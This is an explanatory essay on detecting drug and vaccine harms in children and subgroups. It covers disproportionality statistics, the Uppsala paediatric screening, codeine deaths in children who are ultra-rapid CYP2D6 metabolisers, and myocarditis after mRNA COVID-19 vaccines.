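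Analysts also put an interval around each measure to allow for chance. They usually count a pair as disproportionate if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 1 for the ROR, or above 0 for the IC. A common rule for the PRR requires at least three reports, a PRR of 2 or more, and a chi-square statistic above 4. *A manufacturer-aware cross-system benchmark for pediatric pharmacovigilance signal concordance* (Shi, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. The invented drug passes all of these tests, with a lower limit of 1.9 for its ROR and about 0.5 for its IC.

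Now add the reports on adults to the same database.

| | Drug's reports with a seizure | Other drugs' reports with a seizure | PRR | Seizure reports expected for the drug | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 8 of 200 | 100 of 9,800 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Adults | 32 of 4,800 | 1,900 of 190,000 | 0.7 | 47.6 | −0.6 |
| Everyone | 40 of 5,000 | 2,000 of 199,800 | 0.8 | 49.8 | −0.3 |

In the whole database, the drug has fewer seizure reports than expected, and the signal in children no longer appears. Only 4% of the drug's reports are about children, so the reports about adults determine the result. That share is realistic, since under-18s accounted for 2.9% of all reports in the FAERS data that de Bie and colleagues examined.

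### The 2014 screening

To avoid this problem, Star and colleagues analysed children's reports separately and divided them into four age bands: newborns up to 27 days old, infants from 28 days to 23 months, children aged 2 to 11, and adolescents aged 12 to 17. They left out reports about vaccines and about babies whose mothers had taken a drug during pregnancy, because the centre planned to review those separately. An algorithm removed suspected duplicates.

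They kept a drug-event pair only if it had between 3 and 30 reports among under-18s, the reports came from more than one country, and at least one had arrived since the start of 2012. They set the upper limit because a heavily reported problem is probably already known. This left 24,251 pairs. Many occurred in more than one age band, so the final list had 55,108 combinations of drug, event and age band.

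The centre ranked the list with vigiRank, a statistical model that estimates how likely a group of reports is to be a real signal. The model takes into account whether the reporting is disproportionate, how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, and whether they include a written account of what happened. *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection* (Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues, 2020) gives the requirements for a top score: disproportionate reporting, at least seven countries, four or more reports in the past three years, five with a written account and five with highly complete information.

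The ranked list was still much too long. The assessors had one week and aimed to find 10 to 15 potential signals, as many as the centre's experts could then examine in depth. They tried four filters to decide which combinations to read.

| Filter | Combinations reviewed | Potential signals |
|---|---|---|
| Serious event, drug first reported in the age band since 2009 | 82 | 6 (7%) |
| Serious event, drug first reported in the age band since 2005 | 221 | 10 (5%) |
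| Serious event, any drug | 377 | 19 (5%) |
| No disproportionality in the whole database, and the event is not on US or EU labels | 126 | 13 (10%) |

Some combinations passed more than one filter. The researchers also had to rethink what counts as serious for a child. In earlier screenings, the centre had used a list of critical medical terms, but the list left out diarrhoea, which can kill an infant. This time the researchers checked whether the reports themselves met international criteria for seriousness, which include death and admission to hospital.

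The last filter had the highest yield. It selects pairs like the one in the worked example, where children's reports may contain a pattern that the whole database does not. Pairs that stood out in the whole database were more likely to have come up in an earlier screening.

The team reviewed 472 combinations, less than 1% of the list. Product information already described 62% of them well, and another 32% had a more likely explanation or too little detail to judge. The assessors set two aside until more reports arrived. The other 27 were potential signals, covering 21 different drug-event pairs because some pairs appeared in two age bands. After experts read the cases and searched the literature, the centre published eight signals.

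### The eight signals

| Drug and its use | Suspected harm | Age band | Reports observed | Reports expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomoxetine, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | Dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions) | 2–11 | 20 | 31.9 |
| Atomoxetine | Neutropenia (too few of a type of white blood cell) | 2–11 | 14 | 40.2 |
| | | 12–17 | 15 | 37.8 |
| Dextromethorphan, for coughs | Serious neurological disorders | 2–11 | 15 | 1.6 |
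| Olanzapine, for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | Accidental intake by young children | 2–11 | 11 | 0.2 |
| Temozolomide, for brain tumours | Inflamed oesophagus | 2–11 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Deferasirox, for iron overload | Pancreatitis | 12–17 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Levetiracetam, for epilepsy | Impaired kidney function | 12–17 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Desloratadine, for allergies | Weight gain | 2–11 | 8 | 1.4 |

The counts are for the specific term the screening flagged, such as ataxia (loss of coordination) for dextromethorphan. The experts often read a wider set of reports.

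The signals for deferasirox, levetiracetam and desloratadine led to label changes. A single doctor would have had difficulty spotting any of these three harms. In the nine deferasirox cases with usable dates, pancreatitis began a median of 11 months after treatment started. For desloratadine, the best evidence came from two children who improved when they stopped the drug and got worse again when they restarted it. This sequence, called a positive dechallenge and rechallenge, is hard to explain by coincidence.

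The atomoxetine signals had fewer reports than expected, even within the age band, so disproportionality alone would have missed them. One possible reason is the large number of reports about this drug, each of which raises the expected count for dystonia. De Bie and colleagues found that atomoxetine was the drug most often reported for under-18s in FAERS, and many of those reports said that it had not worked or that the prescribed dose was too high. Doctors could still learn from the individual cases. The centre's expert read 31 reports of dystonia from ten countries, and 13 of the patients had recovered after stopping the drug. In seven of the 31 cases, however, the report also named an antipsychotic, which was the likely cause.

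*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. VigiBase has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight for the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet in 2009 the centre published a signal based on 16 cases from eight countries, because four patients had recovered after stopping the drug and two of them had reacted again after restarting it.

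Six of the eight signals, including all three that changed a label, were also relevant to adults. None of the six was disproportionate in the whole database, so earlier screenings had missed them. Some harms may be easier to see in young people's reports because other causes are rarer at that age. Kidney failure, for instance, is common among old and ill patients, so a few extra reports about an epilepsy drug would not stand out.

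Only the signals for dextromethorphan and olanzapine concerned a special risk to young children, and both were about how children came to take the drug. Authorities had advised in 2008 and 2009 against giving dextromethorphan to young children, but parents continued to give it. The centre found 110 reports of neurological disorders in children under six, most of which did not mention an overdose or accidental intake. The olanzapine reports were mainly about small children who had swallowed an adult's tablets. The screening therefore found no drug reaction clearly specific to children. Star and colleagues acknowledged that they had put much effort into adapting the statistics and too little into guiding assessors to look for harms specific to children.

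The limit of 30 reports may also have hidden some signals, and Star and colleagues thought it might have been too strict. It would exclude any pair as heavily reported as the acne drug isotretinoin and depression, which had 669 reports for under-18s in FAERS. Regulators knew about that pair, but a heavily reported harm can still have aspects nobody has examined in children, such as a higher risk at one age.

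The process was also slow. The data ended in September 2014, and the centre sent most of the signals to national regulators in April and June 2015. The desloratadine signal followed in April 2017, six years after the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre reported increased appetite with the same drug.

### Why the youngest children yielded nothing

No signal came from children under two, who are the most likely to handle a drug differently from adults. The assessors reviewed only 13 combinations for newborns and 37 for infants, compared with 422 for the older bands. The newborn band contains far fewer reports than the band for ages 2 to 11 because it covers less than a month of life rather than ten years. Among newborns, 83% of the combinations had only one or two reports, compared with 69% among infants and about 36% in the two older bands. VigiRank gives combinations with so few reports low scores,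 and the centre ranked all four bands in one list, so combinations from older children pushed them down.

Leaving out exposure during pregnancy removed more of the newborns' reports. According to de Bie and colleagues, this exposure was the most common event reported for newborns in FAERS.

Star and colleagues suggested merging all children under two into one band, using broader medical terms to group similar events, or reviewing the youngest separately. Each option has a drawback. For example, the under-two band mixes newborns, who can barely clear some drugs, with toddlers, who clear them well. This could dilute a signal of harm to newborns, just as including adults dilutes a signal of harm to children.

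In *Drug Side Effects Across Pediatric*, Columbia University researchers divided childhood into seven stages and built a model that shares information between neighbouring stages, so that a weak pattern in toddlers counts for more if infants show it too. They found nearly 20,000 signals. Mahaux, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Safety Subgroups at Risk*, were not convinced that this method performed much better than the simple PRR. So many signals would also be hard to review, since the Uppsala team got through 472 combinations in a week.

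### Adjusting for age or separating the age groups

Analysts can adjust a measure for age or calculate it separately for each age group. To adjust it, they work out the expected count in each age band, then use the total to calculate a single ratio. This adjustment, called a stratified analysis, prevents age differences from creating a false signal.

Fusaroli and colleagues illustrate this with the polio vaccine. VigiBase has 36 reports of stunted growth after the vaccine, against 11 expected. But mainly babies and toddlers receive the vaccine, and doctors are likely to notice poor growth at those ages. Among children from 28 days to two years old there were 34 reports against 31 expected, so the apparent signal came from the children's age.

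Adjusting for age does not help when a drug harms only one age group. For the invented drug, the expected counts are 2.2 for children and 47.6 for adults, or 49.8 together. The observed count is 40, so the age-adjusted ratio is 0.8, the same as before. Calculating the ratio separately for each age group, which is known as subgroup analysis, gives 3.7 for children and 0.7 for adults, a difference that the single ratio hides.

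Some signals appear in a subgroup but not in the database as a whole. VigiBase has 297 reports of hepatitis with the antibiotic ceftriaxone, slightly fewer than the 350 expected. In people over 85, however, there were 31 reports against 13 expected, and hepatitis is now on the label. *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males* describes a signal for the combined antibiotic that was present in men and boys but absent from the full database.

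Sandberg and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared subgroup analysis with adjustment on established drug reactions, using databases of different sizes. Subgroup analysis did better, with the largest gains from separating reports by age, country or region. In the smaller databases, it tended to produce fewer false alarms but also to miss more real reactions, because each subgroup had fewer reports.

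Researchers have also tested the methods on data from children alone. Global Research in Paediatrics (GRiP), an EU-funded project, first needed a set of drug-event pairs already known to be either linked or unrelated. Osokogu, Fregonese and colleagues (2015), in *Pediatric Drug Safety Signal Detection*, reviewed 256 pairs. They accepted 37 as true reactions and 90 as unrelated, and could not classify the remaining 129. Only 17 of the 37 true reactions had evidence from children, and the other 20 relied on evidence from adults.

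*Drug Safety Monitoring in Children* (Osokogu, Dodd and colleagues, 2016) then used this set to test the PRR and a measure with shrinkage, the empirical Bayes geometric mean, on 115,674 FAERS reports about children. The study scored each measure by the chance that it would rank a true reaction above a pair with no link, where 50% is guessing. The PRR scored 73% and the measure with shrinkage 75%, so shrinkage made little difference. This may be because the test used well-studied pairs. Shrinkage should matter most for pairs with only a few reports, and those are rarely certain enough to include in a reference set. Adjusting for age did not improve the scores, but analysing age groups separately revealed four further pairs, including ibuprofen and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot.

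The Uppsala centre later extended subgroup analysis to other traits. Sandberg and colleagues searched 15.4 million VigiBase reports for subgroups defined by age, sex, body weight, pregnancy, underlying illness, country or region. A drug-event pair had to be reported disproportionately often in the subgroup but not in the whole database, and its ratio had to be at least twice as high in the subgroup as elsewhere. Because so many comparisons produce some false alarms by chance, they used a stricter 99.9% interval for a single subgroup. (Checking the same pair after every new batch of reports creates a similar problem, which sequential tests are designed to solve.) Of the 354 candidates they reviewed, seven became published signals. Two concerned people aged 75 and over, and none concerned children.

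Mahaux and colleagues tested the same method in FAERS on 27 cases from 2015 to 2019 in which the European regulator's safety committee had discussed a possible higher risk in a subgroup. The method found two. When they dropped the rule that a drug and side-effect pair must not stand out in the whole database, it found 14, but the number of alerts rose from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. No version of the method found any of the four cases that concerned minors.

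The test was somewhat unfair because the committee had discussed some risks that were never confirmed, and many involved a combination of traits the method does not examine, such as age together with an illness. But even when the researchers left out the cases the method could not properly handle, it missed most of the others, mainly because there were too few reports. Subgroup analysis can reveal a harm that does not show in the overall data, but it has a poor record with children, whose subgroups are small.

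### What distorts a reporting ratio

Even a large ratio in the right subgroup can be a false signal, and duplicate reports are one cause. A company, a doctor and a parent may all report the same child, and if the child took several drugs, each manufacturer may send its own report. Shi and colleagues matched companies' own case numbers to look for cases the companies had filed in both the United States and Canada, but many reports lack such a number. In Zhao and colleagues' study, five cancer drugs and an epilepsy drug each have exactly 19 reports of type 2 diabetes in children, most likely because the same reports list all six drugs. Those reports may describe far fewer than 19 children, since the researchers removed duplicates only when the reports shared an FDA case number.

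Lawsuits can also produce large batches of nearly identical reports. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, after the cancer drug docetaxel, when only 101 would be expected. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95% of them list the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress, and suspect that these reports came from a single court case. Excluding reports that list all seven leaves 67, fewer than the 97 expected.

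Publicity also inflates reports, an effect known as stimulated reporting or notoriety bias. Up to 1998, VigiBase contained one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent study that has since been retracted claimed a link, there were 42 reports, compared with 0.4 expected. Reports of autism after other vaccines also rose. For the MMR vaccine, shrinkage lowers the ratio of observed to expected reports from 105 to about 47, which is still very high. Shrinkage and intervals protect only against chance, so neither can correct for publicity. Analysts can compare the timing of a rise in reports with news coverage, warnings and lawsuits. This does not always show whether the harm is real, since news coverage can also bring a real harm to light.

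Masking has the opposite effect and hides a signal. If one drug has a huge number of reports of an event, it raises the expected count of that event for every other drug. Statins, which lower cholesterol, account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. These reports kept the antidepressant venlafaxine from standing out for rhabdomyolysis until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed them, venlafaxine stood out in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected.

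Analysing a subgroup can reduce masking if the drug responsible is rarely used in that group, but it can also make masking worse. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, had 70 reports of anaemia against 23 expected. Among patients with leukaemia, it had 33 reports against 36 expected, partly because many of the other drugs in that comparison are also associated with anaemia. Cancer drugs could have a similar effect in children's reports, because they often lower blood counts and make up about a sixth of the drugs in FAERS reports on patients aged 2 to 17. This may be another reason atomoxetine had fewer reports of neutropenia than expected.

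Even without these distortions, a reporting ratio does not measure risk. Suppose parents submit 800 more reports about the invented drug, all about a mild rash. Seizures then appear in 8 of the drug's 1,000 reports, and the PRR falls from 3.9 to 0.8, although no child's risk of a seizure has changed. Calculating that risk would require the number of children who took the drug, which the reports do not provide.

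Reporting ratios may still sometimes give a rough idea of risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a study of 15 drug-event pairs in which the ratios correlated with relative risks (the rate of harm in users divided by the rate in a comparison group) from observational studies. But the researchers had picked pairs with evidence strong enough for European regulators to act. With a new signal, the drug may not raise the risk at all. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes how disproportionate reporting led to an alarm about statins and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Neither an FDA investigation nor later population studies found a higher risk.

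Subgroup analysis also requires reports that include the trait in question. Shi and colleagues found no exact age in 42% of FAERS reports and 23% of Canadian ones. According to Mahaux and colleagues, pregnancy and underlying illnesses appear only sporadically, and genetic risk factors are normally missing altogether. If a drug is dangerous only to children with a particular gene, an analyst cannot separate the reports on those children from the rest.

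## Codeine deaths in children with an unrecorded genetic trait

Codeine is an opioid that doctors prescribe for pain and coughs. The FDA first approved it in 1950, and for decades children commonly took it after having their tonsils removed. Normal doses killed a small number of them. At least some of those who died had inherited a trait that makes codeine far more potent, and neither their parents nor their doctors knew it.

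### How a normal dose can become an overdose

Codeine relieves little pain until an enzyme in the liver, CYP2D6, converts some of it into morphine. The amount of morphine depends on a person's gene for this enzyme. *New Evidence about an Old Drug* (Racoosin, Roberson and colleagues, 2013) reports that 75 to 92% of people have enzyme activity in the normal range. Another 5 to 10% have no working copy of the gene, so codeine relieves little or none of their pain. Ultra-rapid metabolisers have extra working copies and produce much more morphine from the same dose. *Relationship Between Severe Respiratory Depression and Codeine-Containing Antitussives in Children* reports that they convert 5 to 30 times the normal amount of codeine.

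Too much morphine slows breathing and can stop it. A child who takes codeine every few hours after an operation keeps adding to the morphine in their blood. In the best-known cases, signs of poisoning appeared within one or two days. The danger is greater after tonsil surgery because many children have it to treat sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Children with disturbed breathing at night are also more sensitive to opioids.

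The trait's frequency varies with ancestry. Racoosin and colleagues report the trait in fewer than 1% of Chinese and Japanese patients. *Pain Management in Children Admitted to the Emergency Room* gives about 3 to 10% for Europe and 10 to 30% for Arabian and north-east African countries. The FDA's general estimate in 2012 was 1 to 7%, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

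### The cases that revealed the trait

The first codeine poisoning that doctors tied to the gene was in an adult. *Codeine intoxication associated with ultrarapid CYP2D6 metabolism* (2004) describes a man with pneumonia who nearly died after taking small doses of codeine for his cough. A genetic test showed that he had at least three working copies of the gene. The gene was only part of the explanation, because his kidneys were also working poorly and his other medicines were blocking a second enzyme.

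Doctors later described cases in children, including, in 2007, a 29-month-old boy who had taken seven doses of codeine after tonsil surgery. *Update of the Scientific Opinion on opium alkaloids in poppy seeds*, a European review, reports that his mother found him unresponsive and not breathing. He had pinpoint pupils, a typical sign of opioid poisoning. He improved somewhat after a dose of naloxone, which blocks opioids, but was left with brain injury.

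In 2009 a group led by Gideon Koren, a paediatrician and pharmacologist in Canada, reported the death of a two-year-old after the same operation. According to *Doing without codeine*, the autopsy found pneumonia and a high level of morphine in the blood. A genetic test showed that the child was an ultra-rapid metaboliser. Koren's group reported three more cases in *More codeine fatalities after tonsillectomy in North American children* (2012). Two of the children had died, and both had extra copies of the gene. The third survived a severe breathing problem and had normal metabolism.

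A child with sleep apnoea can stop breathing after surgery even without codeine. Without the blood and genetic tests, the death could have been mistaken for a complication of surgery or blamed on a parent giving too much. The blood test showed a dangerous amount of morphine. The record of doses suggested that nobody had given too much codeine, and the genetic test showed how a normal dose could have produced so much morphine.

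### What the FDA already had in its database

The FDA began its review in response to the 2012 report from Koren's group. It searched its database of spontaneous reports from 1969 to 1 May 2012 and found ten children who had died after taking codeine and three who had survived an overdose, according to its *Safety review update of codeine use in children* (2013). The 13 children were between 21 months and nine years old, and most seemed to have received appropriate doses. Eight had just had tonsil or adenoid surgery, and three had respiratory infections.

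Thirteen reports in 43 years is about one every three years, too few to attract much attention. Slow breathing is also a well-known effect of opioids, so an assessor screening the database would probably have set these reports aside. A count of breathing problems would not have shown the new finding, that normal doses of codeine could have this effect in certain children.

The reports also lacked the information that would have identified those children. Doctors had described seven of the 13 cases in medical journals, and the FDA knew those children's metaboliser status. Three were ultra-rapid metabolisers, one probably was, and three were normal metabolisers. The other six cases reached the FDA only as reports, and nobody had recorded the children's metaboliser status.

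Surgeons had known about some of these deaths without reporting them. Racoosin and colleagues write that for decades doctors had informally described breathing problems after tonsil surgery but had rarely reported them. In 2012 a committee of the American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery sent surgeons an anonymous survey about such events. The survey found two more deaths of children with sleep apnoea. A genetic test had confirmed that one child, aged three, was an ultra-rapid metaboliser, and a high morphine level suggested that the other, aged 12, was too.

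The FDA (2017) searched again, covering reports from January 1969 to May 2015, and found a higher count of 64 cases of serious breathing problems in under-18s who had taken codeine, including 24 deaths. Of the children who died, 21 were under 12. The two counts aren't directly comparable because the new one covered any serious breathing problem and included three more years, when publicity about codeine may have prompted more reports. Only ten of the 64 reports mentioned the gene, and only 15 gave a blood level of codeine or morphine. In 13 of those 15, the level was above the normal range for treatment.

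### Finding a subgroup that nobody recorded

Better statistical analysis of the same reports would not have solved the problem. Suppose a million children take codeine after tonsil surgery, and 1 in 10,000 would have stopped breathing even without it. If codeine makes this ten times as likely in the 2% who are ultra-rapid metabolisers and does not change the risk for the rest, the total rises from 100 cases to 118, including 20 in ultra-rapid metabolisers. As with the imaginary drug in the first section, the rise is less than twice the variation expected by chance. Here, an analyst also could not examine the subgroup separately, because the trait was not recorded.

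Genetic tests on the affected children would reveal the link much sooner. If doctors tested 30 of the 118, they would expect to find about five ultra-rapid metabolisers. If the trait had nothing to do with the harm, they would expect 0.6, and five or more would turn up by chance in only about one in 3,000 such samples. The doctors would not have to test the million children who took the drug, but they would need to know how common the trait is among similar children, which varies more than tenfold between populations.

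The real cases fit this pattern. Of the ten children in the FDA's later search whose reports mentioned the gene, seven were ultra-rapid metabolisers, and five of those seven died. The FDA's general estimate is that up to 7% of people have the trait, so fewer than one in ten would be expected. The share among all 64 cases is probably lower than seven in ten, because doctors are more likely to test for a trait they already suspect and to publish a case when the test finds it.

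If nobody has recorded the trait that puts people at risk, investigators can find the subgroup only by studying individual cases closely enough to see what the victims have in common, or by guessing the trait and then measuring it. With codeine they could do both, because pharmacologists already knew which enzyme converts codeine to morphine and that its gene varies. When a harm has no known mechanism, investigators have much less idea what to test for. Among chatbot users, traits that usually go unrecorded include a tendency to psychosis or mania and a history of suicide attempts.

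Even the right trait may only roughly identify the people at risk. About 1.7 million children in the United States received a codeine prescription from a retail pharmacy in 2011. If 2% were ultra-rapid metabolisers, that is 34,000 in one year, yet the FDA found only 13 cases in 43 years. Under-reporting may explain part of the gap, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. Most children with the trait probably took codeine without serious harm, and those who died often had another condition, such as sleep apnoea or pneumonia. The children in real danger were therefore a smaller group than those with the trait, and a genetic test alone would not have singled them out.

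### Restricting codeine for every child

Some children with normal metabolism were harmed too. The FDA's first alert, *Codeine Use in Certain Children After Tonsillectomy and/or Adenoidectomy*, described four published cases and attributed the trait to all the children, but one was the survivor with normal metabolism. A normal test result could therefore falsely reassure a doctor, which was one reason the agency decided against recommending genetic tests before treatment. Surgeons would also have had to test a very large number of children to prevent one death.

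In February 2013 the FDA instead announced a boxed warning and a contraindication for codeine in all children having their tonsils or adenoids removed, the situation in which most of the known cases had occurred. A contraindication is a formal instruction not to use a drug in certain patients. In April 2017 the FDA extended the contraindication to all children under 12, whether they were taking codeine for pain or a cough. It also warned against codeine for adolescents who are obese or have sleep apnoea or severe lung disease.

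Other authorities had acted earlier. The WHO removed codeine from its list of essential medicines for children in March 2011 because the drug's safety and effectiveness were "questionable in an unpredictable portion" of children, according to *Codeine Time To Say No* (2016). In June 2013 European regulators limited codeine for pain to children over 12 and ruled it out for under-18s having tonsil surgery for sleep apnoea, according to Bionity's *Restrictions on use of codeine for pain relief in children*. The European Medicines Agency's *Codeine not to be used in children below 12 years* (2015) announced the same age limit for coughs and colds, two years before the FDA set its own.

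Restricting codeine for all children protects those with the trait without anyone having to identify them, but it also denies the drug to the many children it would not have harmed. That loss was small because ibuprofen and other painkillers were available and codeine did not work for everyone. Regulators would find it harder to justify a general ban on a product that most of its users need.

### A retracted case

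A system that relies on a few detailed cases also depends on the honesty of the people who investigate them. In 2006 Koren and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a breastfed baby had died of morphine poisoning because his mother, an ultra-rapid metaboliser, was taking codeine. The journal retracted the report in November 2026. An inquiry by Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, where Koren had worked, concluded that Koren and colleagues had falsified it by omitting key data, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant's death* (2026). The report left out the levels of codeine and paracetamol in the baby's blood and the presence of codeine in his stomach, according to Alberga's *The fallout of a Lancet study* (2026).

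Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026) reports that some toxicologists doubted the case in 2008, asking whether breast milk could carry a fatal dose. A 2020 review calculated that the baby's blood contained about 100 times as much codeine as breast milk should have supplied. The hospital first treated the matter as a scientific disagreement. It investigated again after Parvaz Madadi, a former student of Koren's, re-examined her own work and alleged in January 2026 that Koren had falsified the data.

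By then the case had influenced official advice. In 2017 the FDA recommended that women taking codeine not breastfeed. This was the only infant death it cited, although it also cited studies that found more drowsiness in babies whose mothers took the drug. David Juurlink, one of the 2020 reviewers, argues that the mistaken belief led women to avoid breastfeeding or go without suitable pain relief, and led investigators to blame breast milk for deaths with other causes.

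The retraction does not cover the reports on tonsil surgery, but much of the early genetic evidence came from the same group. The FDA's first search found four children who were ultra-rapid metabolisers or probably were, and three of those cases were from Koren's reports of 2009 and 2012. The link has independent support. The 2004 adult case came from a Swiss group, and the surgeons' survey found a child whose genetic test confirmed the trait. In 2015 French doctors described a five-year-old with three working copies of the CYP2D6 gene who needed resuscitation after a single dose of tramadol following tonsil surgery. Tramadol is another opioid that CYP2D6 makes more potent.

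## Heart inflammation in young men and boys after COVID-19 vaccination

The COVID-19 vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, which use messenger RNA (mRNA), caused myocarditis more often in young men and boys than in other people. Myocarditis is an inflammation of the heart muscle that more often follows a viral infection than vaccination. Many patients recover quickly, but severe cases can end in heart failure. About six months after vaccination began, US regulators added a warning. Codeine, by contrast, had been on sale for decades before anyone linked children's deaths to a gene. The children's medical records did not mention that gene, whereas most health records include age and sex.

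### What the trials could not show

Pfizer tested its vaccine on 12- to 15-year-olds before they became eligible for it. *Safety, Immunogenicity, and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 Covid-19 Vaccine in Adolescents* reports that 2,260 adolescents took part, of whom 1,131 received the vaccine and the rest a placebo. By the rule of three, if a harm appeared in none of the 1,131, its true rate could still be as high as 3/1,131, or about 1 in 377. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 had an 11% chance of appearing at least once in the vaccinated group.

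The chance was smaller still for myocarditis, because it mainly affects boys. If half the vaccinated adolescents were boys, the rates later reported for this age group imply about a 4% chance of a single case. One case would not have proved that the vaccine was the cause, since boys sometimes develop myocarditis without being vaccinated.

The adult trials were much larger, with more than 43,500 participants in Pfizer's and more than 30,000 in Moderna's, though only some of the participants were young men. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* notes that even these trials were too small to detect a harm rarer than 1 in 10,000.

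### From the first reports to a warning

The FDA authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination* states that neither of the main adult trials had reported myocarditis and that the first reports came from Israel in April 2021. Israel had vaccinated early and used Pfizer's vaccine almost exclusively. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* recounts that Israel's health ministry recorded 136 definite or probable cases after two doses between December 2020 and May 2021, and that the European Medicines Agency began a review in April. Doctors soon published case series, including one from the US military and one of seven American adolescents.

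Myocarditis did not stand out in the raw US counts. Only 103 of the 127,496 events reported to VAERS by May 2021 were labelled myocarditis, according to *Myocarditis and Other Cardiovascular Complications of the mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccines*. Most of the first doses had gone to older people and health workers. *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is why the cases surfaced only months after authorisation, when younger people could get the vaccine.

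The United States opened vaccination to 12- to 15-year-olds in May 2021. In June, VAERS had 1,226 reports of myocarditis after 296 million mRNA doses, according to *Myocarditis after COVID‐19 mRNA vaccination*. The overall rate was low, at about four reports per million doses, but by then the CDC was looking at the figures by age and sex. On 23 June its outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, weighed the risk to young people against the benefits and kept the recommendation to vaccinate everyone aged 12 and over. Two days later, about six weeks after boys of 12 to 15 became eligible, the FDA added a warning about myocarditis to the vaccines' fact sheets. European regulators added their own warning in July.

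### Comparing observed cases with expected ones

The most detailed early figures come from Oster and colleagues, who analyzed VAERS reports from 14 December 2020 to 31 August 2021. In that time, 192 million people over 12 received 354 million mRNA doses, and VAERS received 1,991 reports of myocarditis. CDC staff checked the reports against a case definition, using medical records where they could get them. A probable case required new symptoms, abnormal heart tests and no other identifiable cause. A confirmed case also required evidence from a tissue sample or a heart scan. Of the reports, 1,626 met the definition, 208 did not, and 157 lacked enough information to tell.

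The researchers then calculated a rate for each group by dividing its number of cases by the number of doses it had received, which the CDC had been recording throughout the campaign. To judge whether a rate was high, they used an observed-against-expected analysis, which compares the number of cases in a group with the number it would probably have had without the vaccine.

The disproportionality measures in the Uppsala centre's screening also use an expected count, but they calculate it from reports about other drugs. Oster and colleagues calculated theirs from insurance records of hospital patients in 2017 to 2019, before the vaccines existed. Among boys aged 16 and 17, their figures imply a background rate of about 70 cases a year per million. For a million doses and a window of seven days, the expected count is therefore

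1,000,000 × (70 / 1,000,000) × (7 / 365) ≈ 1.3 cases

VAERS had 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine in this group, about 79 times as many. The table gives the figures for males of all ages.

| Age (males) | Cases per million second doses, Pfizer | Cases per million second doses, Moderna | Expected cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 70.7 | Not authorised | 0.5 |
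| 16–17 | 105.9 | Not authorised | 1.3 |
| 18–24 | 52.4 | 56.3 | 1.8 |
| 25–29 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| 30–39 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 40–49 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 50–64 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 65 and over | 0.3 | 0.5 | Not calculated |

Men over 50 had about as many reported cases as expected, so looking only at them would not have revealed the problem. Across all ages and both sexes, there were fewer than four cases per million doses within a week of vaccination. That average is far too low for teenage boys and too high for older people.

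The risk to girls also rose. VAERS received reports of 11 myocarditis cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among girls aged 16 and 17, about 26 times the expected number. This was still only about a tenth of the boys' rate, because myocarditis is normally very rare in girls.

Most of the young patients recovered quickly. Among under-30s with detailed records, 96% were hospitalized, and 87% of those discharged no longer had symptoms when they left. Oster and colleagues found no confirmed myocarditis death in this age group without another identifiable cause. They lacked the information to investigate one probable case, and two other deaths were still under investigation.

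Both the observed and the expected counts could be wrong. Oster and colleagues thought the true rates were probably higher than reported, because nearly all the reports they could check were genuine and some cases must have gone unreported. Their figures amount to about 0.85 cases per 100,000 vaccinated people. *The Importance of Vaccination in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a study that found 2.13 per 100,000 in a large Israeli health system, with the highest rate in males aged 16 to 29. Differences in age and length of follow-up may explain some of the gap, and under-reporting in VAERS could explain much of the rest.

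Publicity, on the other hand, could have inflated the American figures. It gave doctors more reason to test the hearts of young men who had chest pain after a vaccination, and so they found mild cases they would have missed in 2017. But this could hardly produce a 79-fold increase, and it doesn't explain why boys aged 12 to 15 had ten times as many reported cases after the second dose as after the first.

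### Active surveillance in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

VAERS depends on somebody suspecting the vaccine and sending a report, whereas the Vaccine Safety Datalink uses medical records. The CDC has run the Datalink since 1990 with several large American health-care organisations, which link their members' vaccination records to their diagnoses and hospital visits. If a doctor diagnoses myocarditis in a vaccinated member, the case is in the data even if nobody connects it with the vaccine. The Datalink also includes members who stay well, which gives analysts the denominator they need to calculate rates.

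Each week, analysts count how often a possible harm occurs in a risk window, the period after a dose when the vaccine could plausibly cause it. For the COVID-19 vaccines, the main analysis compared people 1 to 21 days past a dose with similar people who were 22 to 42 days past theirs on the same calendar date. Both groups had chosen to be vaccinated. Unvaccinated people would have been a poor comparison group because they may differ in health, age and willingness to see a doctor. Using the same date meant that a wave of infections would affect both groups.

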